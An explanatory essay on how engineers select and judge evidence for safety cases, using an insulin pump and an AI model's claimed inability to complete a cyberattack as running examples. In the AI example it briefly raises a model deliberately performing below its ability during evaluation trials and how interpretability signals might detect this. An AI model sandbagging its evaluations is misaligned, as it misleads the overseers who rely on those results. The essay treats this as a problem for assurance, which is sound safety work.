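# How evidence is chosen for safety cases: its type, the particular item and its dependability

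## Safety cases, claims and the three questions asked of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for railways, cars, nuclear plants, aircraft, medical devices, oil platforms and military equipment. The argument has to persuade somebody other than its writer, usually a regulator or a customer. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), for instance, requires contractors to make the case "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

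Safety cases grew out of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). For a long time, companies had mostly shown that a system was safe by complying with codes written by others. By the early 2000s, according to Kelly (2003) in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, European regulators had moved the responsibility back onto developers and operators, who now had to make their own argument that their systems were safe enough.

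Some safety cases contain poor arguments. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that its safety case had missed the key dangers and was essentially paperwork. He concluded that a careful one would have saved the aircraft. Hawkins attributes part of the problem to material that authors include "just in case", without asking which risk it bears on, so choosing evidence well partly means leaving things out.

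### How claims divide

A claim is a statement about the system that is true or false and that the safety case sets out to support. Hawkins works through a simplified safety case for an infusion pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Nobody could check that claim as worded, so the engineers first define its terms. "The pump" means the device in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers. "Routine use" means use according to the user's guide. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. Under this British test, a developer may stop reducing a tolerable risk only when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the gain.

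The engineers then divide the claim using the hazard log, their running record of what could go wrong. The log has three entries: blood sugar falling below the safe minimum (hypoglycaemia), blood sugar rising above the safe maximum (hyperglycaemia), and infection. For each entry there is a claim that the pump's makers have adequately dealt with that risk. The engineers keep dividing these claims until they reach ones that a test report, an analysis or some other document can support directly. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments* (2002), speak of the leaves of the argument, and "leaf claim" is the usual name for a claim at this lowest level. Engineers often draw the whole argument as a tree, with the top claim at the root and an item of evidence under every leaf.

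Each division of a claim into lower claims is also an assertion, and it can be wrong. In Hawkins's example, a report arrives that some patients had allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps. The log had no entry for this, so all three lower claims could have been true and the top claim still false. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), point out that most steps in a safety case are inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable but don't guarantee it. A safety case therefore needs sound divisions as well as good evidence for its leaf claims. Evidence is chosen when a leaf claim is linked to the items that support it.

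Two invented examples will make that link concrete. One is the software of an insulin pump. Follow Hawkins's tree further down and hypoglycaemia leads, among other causes, to software that orders too much insulin, while hyperglycaemia leads to a blocked tube that nobody notices. That gives two leaf claims:

- The software never commands a dose above the prescribed limit.
- The software sounds its blockage alarm within two seconds.

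The other example is an AI model. Its developer claims that the model, as deployed, cannot complete a defined cyberattack. The developer has written down the attack's target, the tools available and what counts as success. The claim covers the model together with the safeguards around it and the tools that users can connect to it. Unlike the pump claims, which concern behaviour that engineers specified and then built, this claim concerns an ability that training may have produced without anybody specifying it.

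### What a list of techniques leaves out

The pump's engineers have to choose the evidence to put under their two leaves. For safety-critical software, engineers traditionally looked this up in a standard. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level, with higher levels for functions on which more depends. Part 3, on software, lists techniques for each level. The current edition, published by the IEC (2010), the international standards body for electrical technology, replaced the original of 1998. A third edition is in preparation. According to the IEC's timetable, voting on its Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026. The IEC's new text of Part 3 clarifies the requirements on formal (mathematical) methods.

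The techniques in these lists are recommendations, as the equipment maker Omron explains in *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended*, a note on the hardware part of the standard. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to write down the reason.

Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence* (2010), grant that lists of recommended evidence show engineers what kinds exist and help them run an orderly, repeatable process. They object that the lists give no rationale for the particular items, so nobody can tell whether those items suffice to show that a given piece of software is acceptably safe in its setting. Suppose a list recommends functional testing and code review for software of the pump's level. The team can satisfy the list by doing both and filing the reports, without knowing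 whether any test blocked the tube and timed the alarm or whether the reviewers looked at the code that computes the dose.

Eight years earlier, Weaver and colleagues had questioned a more basic assumption behind standards of this type: that software developed to a higher level is less prone to critical failures. This is very hard to check because investigators have trouble detecting software failures in accidents, companies treat their failure data as commercially sensitive, and the safety levels involved are extremely high. As a result, nobody can often establish, before or during operation, whether software developed to a given level achieves it. The lists are also designed for new software written by conventional means, so they are awkward to apply to old code, bought-in products and automatically generated code.

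Hamilton reports in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* that in January 2005 the UK Ministry of Defence stopped mandating specific processes and instead asked suppliers for safety cases with explicit arguments. The ministry's current rules still let contractors choose their methods, provided they justify them as adequate and suitable. This is fair, but contractors must now work out what such a justification looks like, which a list of required processes, despite its faults, had seemed to settle.

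### The three questions

Hawkins and Kelly answer that engineers should start from the claim and choose evidence for its ability to address that claim. For any item on offer they ask:

1. Is this type of evidence capable of supporting the claim?
2. Is this particular item of that type capable of supporting it?
3. Can the engineers trust the item to deliver what they expect of it?

"Type" refers to how the evidence comes about, whether by testing, analysis, review or field experience. It is a separate question because evidence can fail to support a claim however well the work is done. A fault tree, for instance, is a diagram that traces how a known hazard could arise, so even a well-drawn one cannot show that the engineers have found all the hazards. A code review may be the right type of evidence but useless because the reviewers read an older version of the code. A test campaign may suit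 the claim and cover the right version but still be misleading because the test tool records passes that never took place.

Engineers ask the questions in this order, moving to the next when the answer is yes. If the answer is no, they must find other evidence or change the argument, then start again from the first question. Often the answer is unclear, so they look for supporting information about the evidence, such as the testers' qualifications. Finally, they record why the evidence is sufficient. The order saves work because there is little point in auditing a test laboratory if no test could settle the claim. Hawkins and Kelly call the approach lightweight and report "encouraging results" from case studies, but they give no measurements, so for now the case for the approach rests on its reasoning.

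Weaver and colleagues had earlier asked similar questions, judging the evidence for a leaf claim by its relevance (how directly it addresses the claim), coverage (what proportion of the claim it addresses) and independence (how far several items support the same claim through diverse approaches). If software depends on four resources and an analysis deals with two of them, the analysis has 50% coverage. They also suggested a fourth characteristic, integrity or thoroughness, but left it for future work. Hawkins and Kelly later included relevance and coverage among the checks on the particular item, and made trustworthiness, which they also describe as integrity or rigour, a separate question. Their method uses independence, which is a property of several items taken together, to compensate for weak evidence.

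These questions can reveal what Hawkins and Kelly call an assurance deficit, a weakness in the evidence or the argument that could undermine confidence in a claim. Hawkins and colleagues later widened the term to any gap in knowledge that rules out total confidence. By that definition every safety case has many deficits, because nobody has complete knowledge of a system and its surroundings. *3.2.2 Managing assurance deficits*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, acknowledges this. The developer can change the design, restrict how people use the system, obtain the missing information, or accept the risk. As experience in operation fills the gap, the developer may be able to relax any restrictions.

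An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge, and is not yet evidence that something is wrong. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a program that must always return a value. Nobody has analysed its control flow, the order in which its instructions can run, so nobody knows whether it might get stuck in an endless loop. An analysis might support the claim that the program always returns a value, or it might find such a loop and refute the claim. The useful question is how likely it is to refute the claim. Counter-evidence could lie anywhere, but a list of known gaps at least gives the engineers somewhere to start looking.

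### Nothing is evidence by itself

In the NASA paper *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023) argue that a thing such as a test report or an analysis is evidence only in relation to some proposition, not in itself. Their example is a rock lying on the floor beyond a broken window. Someone who wonders how the window broke will take the rock as evidence that a rock broke it, while someone who wonders about a scratch on the floor will take the same rock as evidence that a rock made the scratch. A claim to "have evidence" is therefore incomplete unless it states the proposition.

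The sentence has a second gap. Two people may agree that the rock is there and disagree about whether it counts, because one of them believes that it was lying in that exact spot before the window broke. Whether something is evidence depends on background beliefs like this one, and people seldom state them. McCardel and colleagues offer a procedure for bringing them out:

- State what you are presenting as a proposition, X: there is a rock on the floor beyond the broken window.
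- State the conclusion, Y: a rock broke the window.
- Imagine a smart and generally well-informed opponent who accepts X and denies Y. Ask what this person might believe, and add your own contrary beliefs as premises: the rock was not there before, and nothing else near the window could have broken it.
- Join these with "therefore, likely", or with a stronger or weaker qualifier if the support deserves one.

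The word "likely" has to stay because all the premises could be true without a rock having broken the window. Somebody may have broken it with a hammer, put the rock on the floor and taken the hammer away. Adding a premise that whenever all these things hold, a rock broke the window would make the argument deductively valid, but that premise is false. McCardel and colleagues are equally wary of replacing "likely" with an exact probability, because engineers can rarely calculate one and a precise figure then gives an unjustified sense of clarity.

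One of their examples shows the trouble with lists. An aircraft maker claims that its software satisfies the requirements that the aircraft's design places on it. As evidence, it offers assessors' finding that the software meets the objectives of DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard. The opponent might dispute the assessors' qualifications, or whether an assessment can establish that software meets the objectives at all. The opponent might also deny that meeting the objectives ensures adequate quality in *this* software. The paper acknowledges that software developed to the standard has an excellent safety record, but people sometimes find defects in it, and the standard may suit some techniques badly, such as neural networks. The premise that meeting the objectives ensures adequate quality is the rationale that Hawkins and Kelly found missing, and a developer who only reports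 compliance never has to write it down.

The three questions can help predict the opponent's objections. Suppose the pump's engineers report ten thousand test runs with no excessive dose. An opponent who accepts the report can still object that no number of runs shows the software will never give an excessive dose, that the runs used last month's version, or that the test rig would not have detected an excessive dose. These objections concern, in order, the type of evidence, the particular item and its trustworthiness, and the engineers need a different answer to each.

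The AI developer is in a similar position after trials in which the model failed every attempt at the attack. The opponent may suspect that a more skilled user would have got further with the model, that the trials left out a tool that customers can connect, or that the model performed below its real ability. The failures are very good evidence that the model did not complete the attack in those trials, but how well they support the claim that it is unable to do so depends on how well the developer can answer these objections.

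## Whether a type of evidence can support a claim

The opponent objects that no number of test runs can rule out an excessive dose. This objection applies to testing as a type of evidence. The other types have limits too, and how much a limit matters depends on the claim.

### The four types

Hawkins and Kelly sort software evidence by how it comes about:

- Testing is any evidence from executing the software.
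- Analysis is evidence from a repeatable and objective examination of an artefact, which can be anything the developers have produced, such as a specification, a design or the code. It includes formal proof.
- Review is evidence from a person's subjective assessment of an artefact.
- Field experience is evidence from the operation of a system, either this one or a similar one.

Analysis and review can both be applied to the same code. Suppose the pump's engineers want to know how large a dose the code can order. For analysis, they can run a tool that computes from the code the highest value the dose variable can take. Anybody who runs the same tool on the same code will get the same number. For review, they can ask an experienced programmer to read the code and say whether it looks right, but a second programmer may well disagree.

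The line is less clean than these definitions suggest. Hawkins and Kelly themselves warn that analysis by non-formal methods may not be repeatable, although repeatability is what is supposed to make it analysis. Fault trees show the difficulty. Once somebody has drawn the tree, everyone who does the arithmetic gets the same answer, but two teams who start from a blank page will probably draw different trees. Deciding what could go wrong is closer to review, and calculating the consequences is analysis. So instead of arguing about the label for the whole document, it helps to ask at each step whether another competent team would have got the same result. (They could all get the same wrong result, of course. A timing tool with an incorrect model of the pump's processor gives the same incorrect figure every time.)

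### Four kinds of claim

Engineers usually design software in stages, turning each safety requirement into more detailed ones until they reach the code. Hawkins and Kelly expect a safety argument about such software to need evidence for four kinds of claim, and they suggest a possible source of evidence for each:

- The software meets a safety requirement. Both of the pump's leaf claims are of this kind. Test results could support them.
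- Each stage of the design correctly captures the requirements of the stage above, which engineers call decomposition. A formal proof that two specifications are equivalent could support this.
- The developers have not introduced hazardous errors into the design. Two parts of the pump's program might write to the same piece of memory and corrupt the dose, for instance, although no requirement mentions memory. A manual design review could support this claim.
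- The developers have assessed how the software behaves when it fails dangerously, for example if the pump restarts halfway through a dose. Field experience of similar systems could support this.

The AI developer's claim fits the scheme only in part, because the model's skill at cyberattacks does not come from a chain of requirements that can be traced through the design. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why a system might be unable to do something. Its developers may have put controls around the model, such as removing its network connection, or the model itself may lack the ability or refuse to use it. The developer's claim relies on both. Engineers designed the safeguards and can examine them much as they would examine the pump's code. For the model itself, the developer has to rely mainly on adversarial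 testing, in which testers try hard to make the system do what it is supposed to be unable to do, because developers cannot yet reliably determine a large model's abilities from its internal workings.

### Matching types to claims

Hawkins and Kelly propose a table that sets types of evidence against kinds of claim, with the role and the limits of each type in every cell. They offer it as an example and complete it for two kinds of claim about functional requirements, which concern what the software must do:

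| Type of evidence | The requirement is satisfied: the software always provides the required output when needed | The requirement is correctly decomposed: the more detailed specification captures it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Shows that each test case produces the required output. The cases may not trigger every possible output. | Not applicable |
| Analysis | Shows that inputs always lead to the expected output. Depends on accurate assumptions about the model and the hardware; non-formal methods may not be repeatable. | Shows that the detailed specification is equivalent to the one above it. Depends on accurate modelling assumptions. |
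| Review | Looks for mistakes in the design or code that would stop the software meeting the requirement. Cannot directly show that the software meets it; subjective and not repeatable. | Checks that the two specifications are equivalent. Subjective and not repeatable. |
| Field experience | Finds relevant errors that occur in use. May leave other errors undiscovered; the earlier environment may differ from the new one. | Not applicable |

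For satisfaction claims, only analysis addresses whether the claim always holds. Testing covers only the cases that the testers ran. Review can remove reasons for doubt, but a reviewer who finds no mistakes has not observed the pump in operation. Field experience is relevant only when something goes wrong.

Hawkins and Kelly give no reason for the "not applicable" entries, but it is probably that a decomposition claim compares two specifications, while testing and field experience are about a running system. Suppose the alarm has to sound within two seconds of a blockage, and the designers allow 1.2 seconds for the sensor to report the blockage and one second for the software to react. Adding the two figures gives 2.2 seconds, which shows that the decomposition is wrong, even though the sensor and the software can each pass their own tests.

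The finished pump can also pass if the sensor on the test bench takes only 0.8 seconds, because the alarm then sounds after 1.8 seconds. If the manufacturer later switches to a cheaper sensor that takes 1.1 seconds, still within its allowance, the alarm will sound after 2.1 seconds. The earlier passes were evidence about that pump, but they did not support the claim that the designers had divided the two seconds correctly.

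"Not applicable" is still slightly too strong. If the parts on the bench had used their full allowances, the test would have exposed the mistake. Testing and field experience can therefore refute a decomposition claim, though they can do little to establish one. A team that took the table literally might ignore a failed test because it was filed under a different claim.

Review can provide evidence long before there is anything to run, because reviewers can work on documents. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a handbook on reliability and maintainability, recommends inspecting specifications, designs, code, test plans and test results to find errors and to check each item against the higher-level specification.

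In the row for the absence of design errors, Hawkins and Kelly again mark testing and field experience as not applicable, but leave the entries for analysis and review unfinished. The example has no row for hazardous failure behaviour. Anyone who adopts the method has to complete the table for their own system, which is a lot of work, and two teams might complete it differently. But an assessor can then see from the table which limits the developers had in mind and argue about them.

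### Functional, timing and value requirements

Hawkins and Kelly also divide requirements into functional, timing and value requirements, because strong evidence for one type may be weak for another. Weaver and colleagues similarly divided software failures into outputs that are missing or unwanted, outputs that come early or late, and outputs with the wrong value.

The pump has all three. The functional requirement is that the alarm sounds at all when the tube is blocked. Testing provides strong evidence for this because the engineers can block a real tube and listen for the alarm, which checks the sensor and the loudspeaker as well as the code. Analysis of the code alone would leave out the behaviour of the tube.

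That the alarm sounds within two seconds is a timing requirement, and here a few successful tests are much less reassuring. The alarm may usually take half a second and take three only when a blockage coincides with a low battery and a button press. A reviewer reading the code is unlikely to notice this either. Weaver and colleagues describe three ways of arguing about late outputs, each with its own evidence:

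- Late outputs cannot occur. This calls for analysis of the code's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take to run, and of the schedule by which the processor shares its time among tasks.
- Late outputs are sufficiently improbable. Testing could support this, together with an analysis of how often different inputs arise in use.
- The system detects late outputs and deals with them. The engineers might analyse a watchdog timer, a separate clock that steps in when the software takes too long, and show that it has to do so rarely enough to be tolerable.

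The right type of evidence depends on whether the leaf claim says that something always holds or limits how often it fails. A claim of "always within two seconds" needs analysis, while testing may support a claim of "late in fewer than one blockage in ten thousand".

Whether a type of evidence can support a claim also depends on the system's design. If a reading from the pressure sensor triggers the alarm code, a late reading makes the alarm late, so the timing claim has to cover the software that handles the sensor. If the alarm code instead runs at fixed intervals and uses the latest stored reading, a slow sensor cannot delay it. The code may then work from an out-of-date pressure and miss the blockage, but Weaver and colleagues would treat that as a problem of value. Even the analysis best suited to a timing claim leaves some doubt. Aviation's DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, requires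 developers to determine the correctness of the worst-case execution time, but Graydon points out in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* that nobody can do this beyond any doubt.

The limit on the dose is a value requirement. The claim that the dose never exceeds this limit must hold for every combination of prescription, blood sugar reading and earlier doses that the code may encounter, and there may be millions. Testers can try only a small part of these, but a range analysis of the dose variable can cover them all. The analysis will not reveal a limit written in the wrong unit in the specification, since the code may follow the specification perfectly. A nurse or pharmacist reading the specification might spot the mistake at once.

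### Would a general ranking do?

Choosing evidence would be simpler if the types had a fixed ranking, and Defence Standard 00-56 contains the beginnings of one. In the mandatory part of Issue 4, published in 2007, the UK Ministry of Defence told contractors to provide objective evidence "where possible", which puts testing and analysis ahead of review among the four types. The ministry did not rank the types any further in that part. It required the quantity and quality of evidence to match the system's risk, complexity and unfamiliarity, and it wanted diverse evidence so that an error in one item would not undermine the whole argument. A second, non-mandatory part gave guidance on how to comply. Issue 4 is no longer in force. The ministry now pairs Issue 8 of the requirements with guidance from October 2023.

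When two types of evidence can support a claim equally well, it is sensible to choose the more objective one, which depends less on a particular person's judgement. An assessor can repeat a calculation more easily than an opinion. Review is also often the cheapest option, and a developer under pressure may be tempted to have colleagues approve a design that nobody has analysed.

A ranking of evidence that puts testing first does not work as a general rule. Review can help support the claim that the designers divided the two seconds correctly, but testing cannot. The ranking is even less suited to the claim that two seconds is soon enough to protect the patient. Running the software cannot settle that claim, and a proof would have to start from a medical assumption about how long a patient can safely go without insulin. Somebody with clinical knowledge has to judge that assumption, perhaps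 with the help of patient data.

The limits of a type of evidence also matter more in some systems than in others. In *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, which introduces a "standard of best practice" for complying with Issue 4, Menon, Hawkins and colleagues observe that the same assurance deficit can be negligible in one system's argument and intolerable in another's. If a mechanical valve in the pump prevents large overdoses whatever the software does, the engineers might accept testing alone for the software's dose limit. Without the valve, they would need much more evidence. No ranking of types can take the valve into account, because a type describes only how the evidence was produced.

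The preference for objective evidence works better as a tie-breaker, used to choose among the types that remain after the engineers have dropped those that cannot support the claim. The ministry may have meant something like this, since it wrote "where possible".

### Field experience

Weaver and colleagues gave in-service history a supporting role. They called it reinforcement, meaning evidence that lets engineers extend primary evidence to a more demanding claim than the primary evidence could support alone. If five thousand pumps have run for a year without a reported overdose, that record comes from real use and is a larger trial than most manufacturers could afford, but under this classification it would still be reinforcement.

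A year without failure reports is evidence of reliability only if failures would have led to reports. *Software Reliability Evaluation*, a chapter of guidance for engineers, warns that manual reporting schemes suffer from under-reporting and misdiagnosis, especially when a failure is brief or somebody repairs the system on the spot. Pump users would be prone to both. Few patients time an alarm, so hardly anyone would report one that came a second late, and a doctor might blame a moderate overdose on a missed meal. Built-in monitoring can give more accurate data. Failure data can also be hard to get, because very few commercial software suppliers will share their failure records with potential users.

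The same guidance accepts operational history as valid evidence if people have used the product in a range of applications that cover the most typical inputs well, and the supplier keeps good records of versions and users' problems. But a safety claim often depends on how the product handles untypical inputs. A thousand pumps used in much the same way can run for a huge number of hours and all leave the same rare combinations of inputs untried.

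A changed environment makes this worse. If the pump rounds doses to the nearest 0.1 units, a dose can be off by up to 0.05 units. That is an error of 0.5% in an adult's dose of 10 units, which nobody would notice. In a small child's dose of 0.1 units, it is an error of 50%. Years of trouble-free use by adults would be almost no evidence that the pump was safe for children, even though the software had not changed.

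A new version raises a different problem, because an edit can add a mistake to a function that has worked for ten years. Software does not wear out, and its failures come from such mistakes in the design or code. After the edit, the ten-year record describes code that is no longer in the pump. The engineers can still use some of that record as evidence if they show that the edit could not have affected the function, which requires analysis.

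AI models change more often than pumps. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on models that outside suppliers may update without notice, so the deploying company cannot freeze the configuration it assessed. A new tool or a different prompt can also change a model's behaviour. The cyberattack claim has a further reporting problem that the pump does not, because a user who succeeds in the attack has good reason not to report it. Months of use without a known attack are therefore weak evidence that the model cannot carry one out.

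Field experience is much better at showing that something is wrong. A single confirmed overdose refutes the claim that the software never orders one, however many years passed without one. Field experience can also reveal hazards that nobody had thought of. In Hawkins's example, the use of earlier pumps revealed the allergic reactions, which the engineers would probably not have found by testing the dose software. In Issue 4, the Ministry of Defence provided for both uses by requiring contractors to analyse incidents and near misses in the system and in similar ones, and to record operating data to validate the safety case. If the data might refute the case, the contractor had to find out what was happening and correct it.

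### Simulation, AI graders and interpretability

Some evidence does not fall neatly under any of the four types. "Simulation", for example, can mean at least two things. If the engineers connect the pump's real code to a simulated patient, this is testing because they are running the software, although the result depends on how closely the simulated patient resembles a real one. If they also simulate the pump, using a mathematical model written before the code existed, this is analysis because they are examining a model. This second kind of simulation can help support a decomposition claim, which testing cannot do. The AI developer's trials are testing even if the target is an imitation of a company's network, because the real AI model is running. Whether the imitation is good enough belongs under the question about the particular item.

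Grades that an AI model gives to another model's output are harder to classify. Suppose the developer has records of five hundred attempts at the attack. A simple program can check whether the model obtained a secret file, but the developer may also want to know how close the failed attempts came to success, and may have a second model read the records and grade them. Each grade is an assessment of an artefact, so it should be either analysis or review. Hawkins and Kelly's definition of analysis requires evidence to be both repeatable and objective. The grade may be repeatable, if the grader always gives the same record the same score, but it may not be objective, because the standard ("close to success") may be as vague as any human reviewer's. Hawkins and Kelly's definition of review does not fit either, since they describe review as manual.

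It is safer to treat grades produced by a machine as review than as analysis, because calling them analysis would imply that they are objective, which nobody has shown. The developer then has to ask the same questions as for a human reviewer, including whether the grader is competent and whether other graders would agree.

Evidence from interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, is similarly hard to assign to a single type. The developer might look for an internal signal that tends to appear when the model deliberately performs below its ability. If the signal is absent from the failed attacks, that is some evidence that the model was really trying. Running the model is testing, and measuring the signal by a fixed procedure is analysis. Deciding that the signal indicates deliberate underperformance may also take a good deal of judgement.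 The result has the limits of all three steps, because the model may behave differently in attempts that nobody ran, the measurement may miss part of the signal, and the interpretation may be mistaken. Classifying the result only as analysis would hide the limits of the testing and the interpretation.

### Seven categories for AI systems

Lee and colleagues propose a finer division for AI, based on a review of 112 studies. They name seven categories of evidence and say what assessors should look at in each:

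| Category | What it includes | What to look at | Nearest of the four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Functional, stress and adversarial tests; user studies | Representative data, reproducible procedures, coverage of operating contexts | Testing |
| Comparative benchmarking | Comparisons with people or other systems on the same measures | Fair comparison, equivalent scope, statistical significance | Testing |
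| Model-based risk analysis | Probabilistic risk models and simulations | Transparent assumptions, calibration against real data, sensitivity to parameters | Analysis |
| Expert-derived | Expert assessments, scenario exercises, forecasts | Diverse expertise, transparent reasoning, stated uncertainty | Review |
| Formal verification | Proofs and related checks of specified properties | Soundness, qualified tools, match between the verified model and the real system | Analysis |
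| Operational and field data | Logs, monitoring, audit trails, approval records | Recency, authenticity, traceability to versions | Field experience |
| Mechanistic | Interpretability and some formal verification | No separate list; general criteria such as independence and reproducibility apply | Mostly analysis |

The finer division is most useful for separating kinds of analysis. The older scheme counts proofs, risk models and interpretability results all as analysis, but they go wrong in different ways. A proof may be sound but describe a model that differs from the real system, while a risk model may depend on a guessed probability. Separate categories make it harder for a developer to claim the credibility of a formal proof for a calculation that has little in common with one.

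Separating benchmarking from other tests also helps because it draws attention to comparative claims, such as the claim that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one. Such a claim is reassuring only if the last model was safe. Lee and colleagues found that studies making comparative claims frequently did not report how well the safety of the comparison system had been established.

Unlike Hawkins and Kelly, who sort evidence by how it comes about, Lee and colleagues do not follow a single principle in their categories. "Comparative" describes what the developer compares a result with, and "mechanistic" describes what the result explains. The categories also overlap, since formal verification appears in two of them and simulations can be either empirical or model-based. Lee and colleagues accept this and say that they did not intend the categories to be mutually exclusive. Approval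 records fit poorly with field data because they show that somebody authorised the system, not how it behaved. AI graders have no category of their own.

Studies in the literature use some types of evidence much more than others. About forty explicitly offer empirical evidence, while six offer mechanistic evidence, and at most a tenth link their claims to monitoring and governance after release. Safety cases for AI therefore depend heavily on testing, the type of evidence whose limits the opponent raised first.

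## What testing can show

The objection that no number of test runs can rule out an excessive dose is an old one. Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Hawkins and Kelly quote this remark as an example of a limit on a whole type of evidence.

Dijkstra had in mind a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The computer would need only a tiny fraction of those pairs, but nobody knew which ones, so users needed the circuit to multiply every pair correctly. Testing a sample might miss a whole class of awkward multiplications. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration that the circuit worked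 had to take its internal structure into account.

A processor that does a billion multiplications a second could finish Dijkstra's test in about seven months, but it would need about 10²² years to test every pair of 64-bit numbers, which are now common.

The exceptions are programs that have few possible inputs and keep no memory of earlier ones, because testers can try every input. A start-up check that reads three switches, for example, has only eight cases. The pump's dose software is not one of these exceptions, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, believe are very rare.

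### No faults, or few failures

Testing is more useful for a weaker claim. Compare these two:

- The software contains no fault that could cause an excessive dose.
- The software orders an excessive dose in fewer than one run in a thousand.

A test run with no failures cannot establish that a system has no faults, because a fault may lie in a combination that nobody tried. A claim about how often the system fails can be true even if the system has faults, provided that they rarely cause trouble, as is the case with many faults. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

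Bishop and colleagues argue that probability applies to software because we are uncertain which inputs cause failures and when those inputs will arise. They are replying to some software experts who used to object that an input that makes a program fail once will make it fail every time. Even if the pump's code is completely predictable, nobody can predict when a patient will press a button just as the battery runs low and the tube blocks.

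To support the pump's two leaf claims by testing alone, engineers have to reword them as limits on how often the software fails, then check that these weaker claims are still enough to support the claim above them.

### How many failure-free tests

A demand is an occasion on which the software has to act, such as a blockage that should set off the alarm. If the software fails on a fraction p of demands, it handles one correctly with probability 1 − p and, if demands are independent, n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Software that fails on a fraction p or more of demands therefore has at most this chance of passing n tests without a failure.

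The engineers want the chance to be small. If C is the confidence they require, they need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of failure-free demands:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

For a failure rate below one in a thousand at 99% confidence, this is −4.60517 / −0.0010005, or 4,602.9, so the engineers need 4,603 demands without a failure. (Bishop and colleagues use the same example and give 4,602.) When p is small, n is close to 4.6/p at 99% confidence and 3/p at 95%. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many demands. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more.

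| Claim | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 demands | 299 demands | 459 demands |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands | 2,995 demands | 4,603 demands |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | 29,956 demands | 46,050 demands |
| Fewer than 1 in a billion hours | 3.0 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

The pump's engineers could do some of this testing. To show that the alarm is late in fewer than one blockage in ten thousand, they need 46,050 blockages in which the alarm sounds on time. If a test rig can block the tube, time the alarm and clear the tube in a minute, the tests take 32 days.

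The dose software is harder to assess by testing. After ten thousand runs without an excessive dose, testers can be 99% confident only that the software orders such a dose in fewer than about 1 in 2,170 runs. If the pump calculates a dose every five minutes, that limit would still allow an excessive dose every seven or eight days.

For a system that runs continuously, engineers can count hours instead of demands. The usual limit for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft is one per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the limit isn't excessive. But testing for it would take 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, the test would still take 525 years.

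In this formula, "99% confidence" means that software that fails once in a thousand demands would pass the test at most 1% of the time. It is not the probability that the claim is true. If a laboratory tests 1,000 programs, of which 990 fail once in a thousand demands and ten never fail, about ten of the bad programs will pass 4,603 demands without failure, along with the ten good ones. A program that passes therefore has about an even chance of being good. How much a clean test should reassure someone depends on what they had reason to believe about the program beforehand.

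### What the formula assumes

The calculation holds only if the demands are independent and drawn from real use, the system stays the same, and somebody judges every outcome correctly.

Drawing demands from real use means selecting each test case with the same probability as it has in operation. Testers who are looking for faults usually concentrate instead on extreme values, where programmers often make mistakes. This works well for finding faults, but it does not give the failure rate that patients will experience. A team may therefore need two test campaigns, one to find faults and another to estimate how often the finished software fails.

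The system has to stay the same because test results apply to the version that was tested. If the pump fails once and the engineers don't change the software, they can still support the claim of one in a thousand, but they need about 6,600 demands in total instead of 4,603. If they repair the fault, they have to start counting again unless they can justify keeping the earlier results, as Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

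A test oracle is whatever decides if a test passes or fails. With a faulty oracle, a test can pass whatever the software does, so *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) treats the oracle's soundness as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Even a perfect comparison with the requirements can mislead if the requirements are wrong. According to Daniels and Tudor, the flight control software in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents implemented its requirements correctly, but those requirements led it to push the nose fully down after a sensor failed. A test against the requirements would have counted this as a pass.

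### Very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody can demonstrate the most demanding failure rates before a system enters service. In their analysis, an observer with no prior belief about the software, who has seen it run for t₀ hours without failure, should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore give it an even chance of surviving another thousand, but only about one chance in a thousand of surviving a further million. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failure.

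An observer who starts with favourable beliefs about a system needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one example, the observer wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The observer must have more or less believed this conclusion before the test began.

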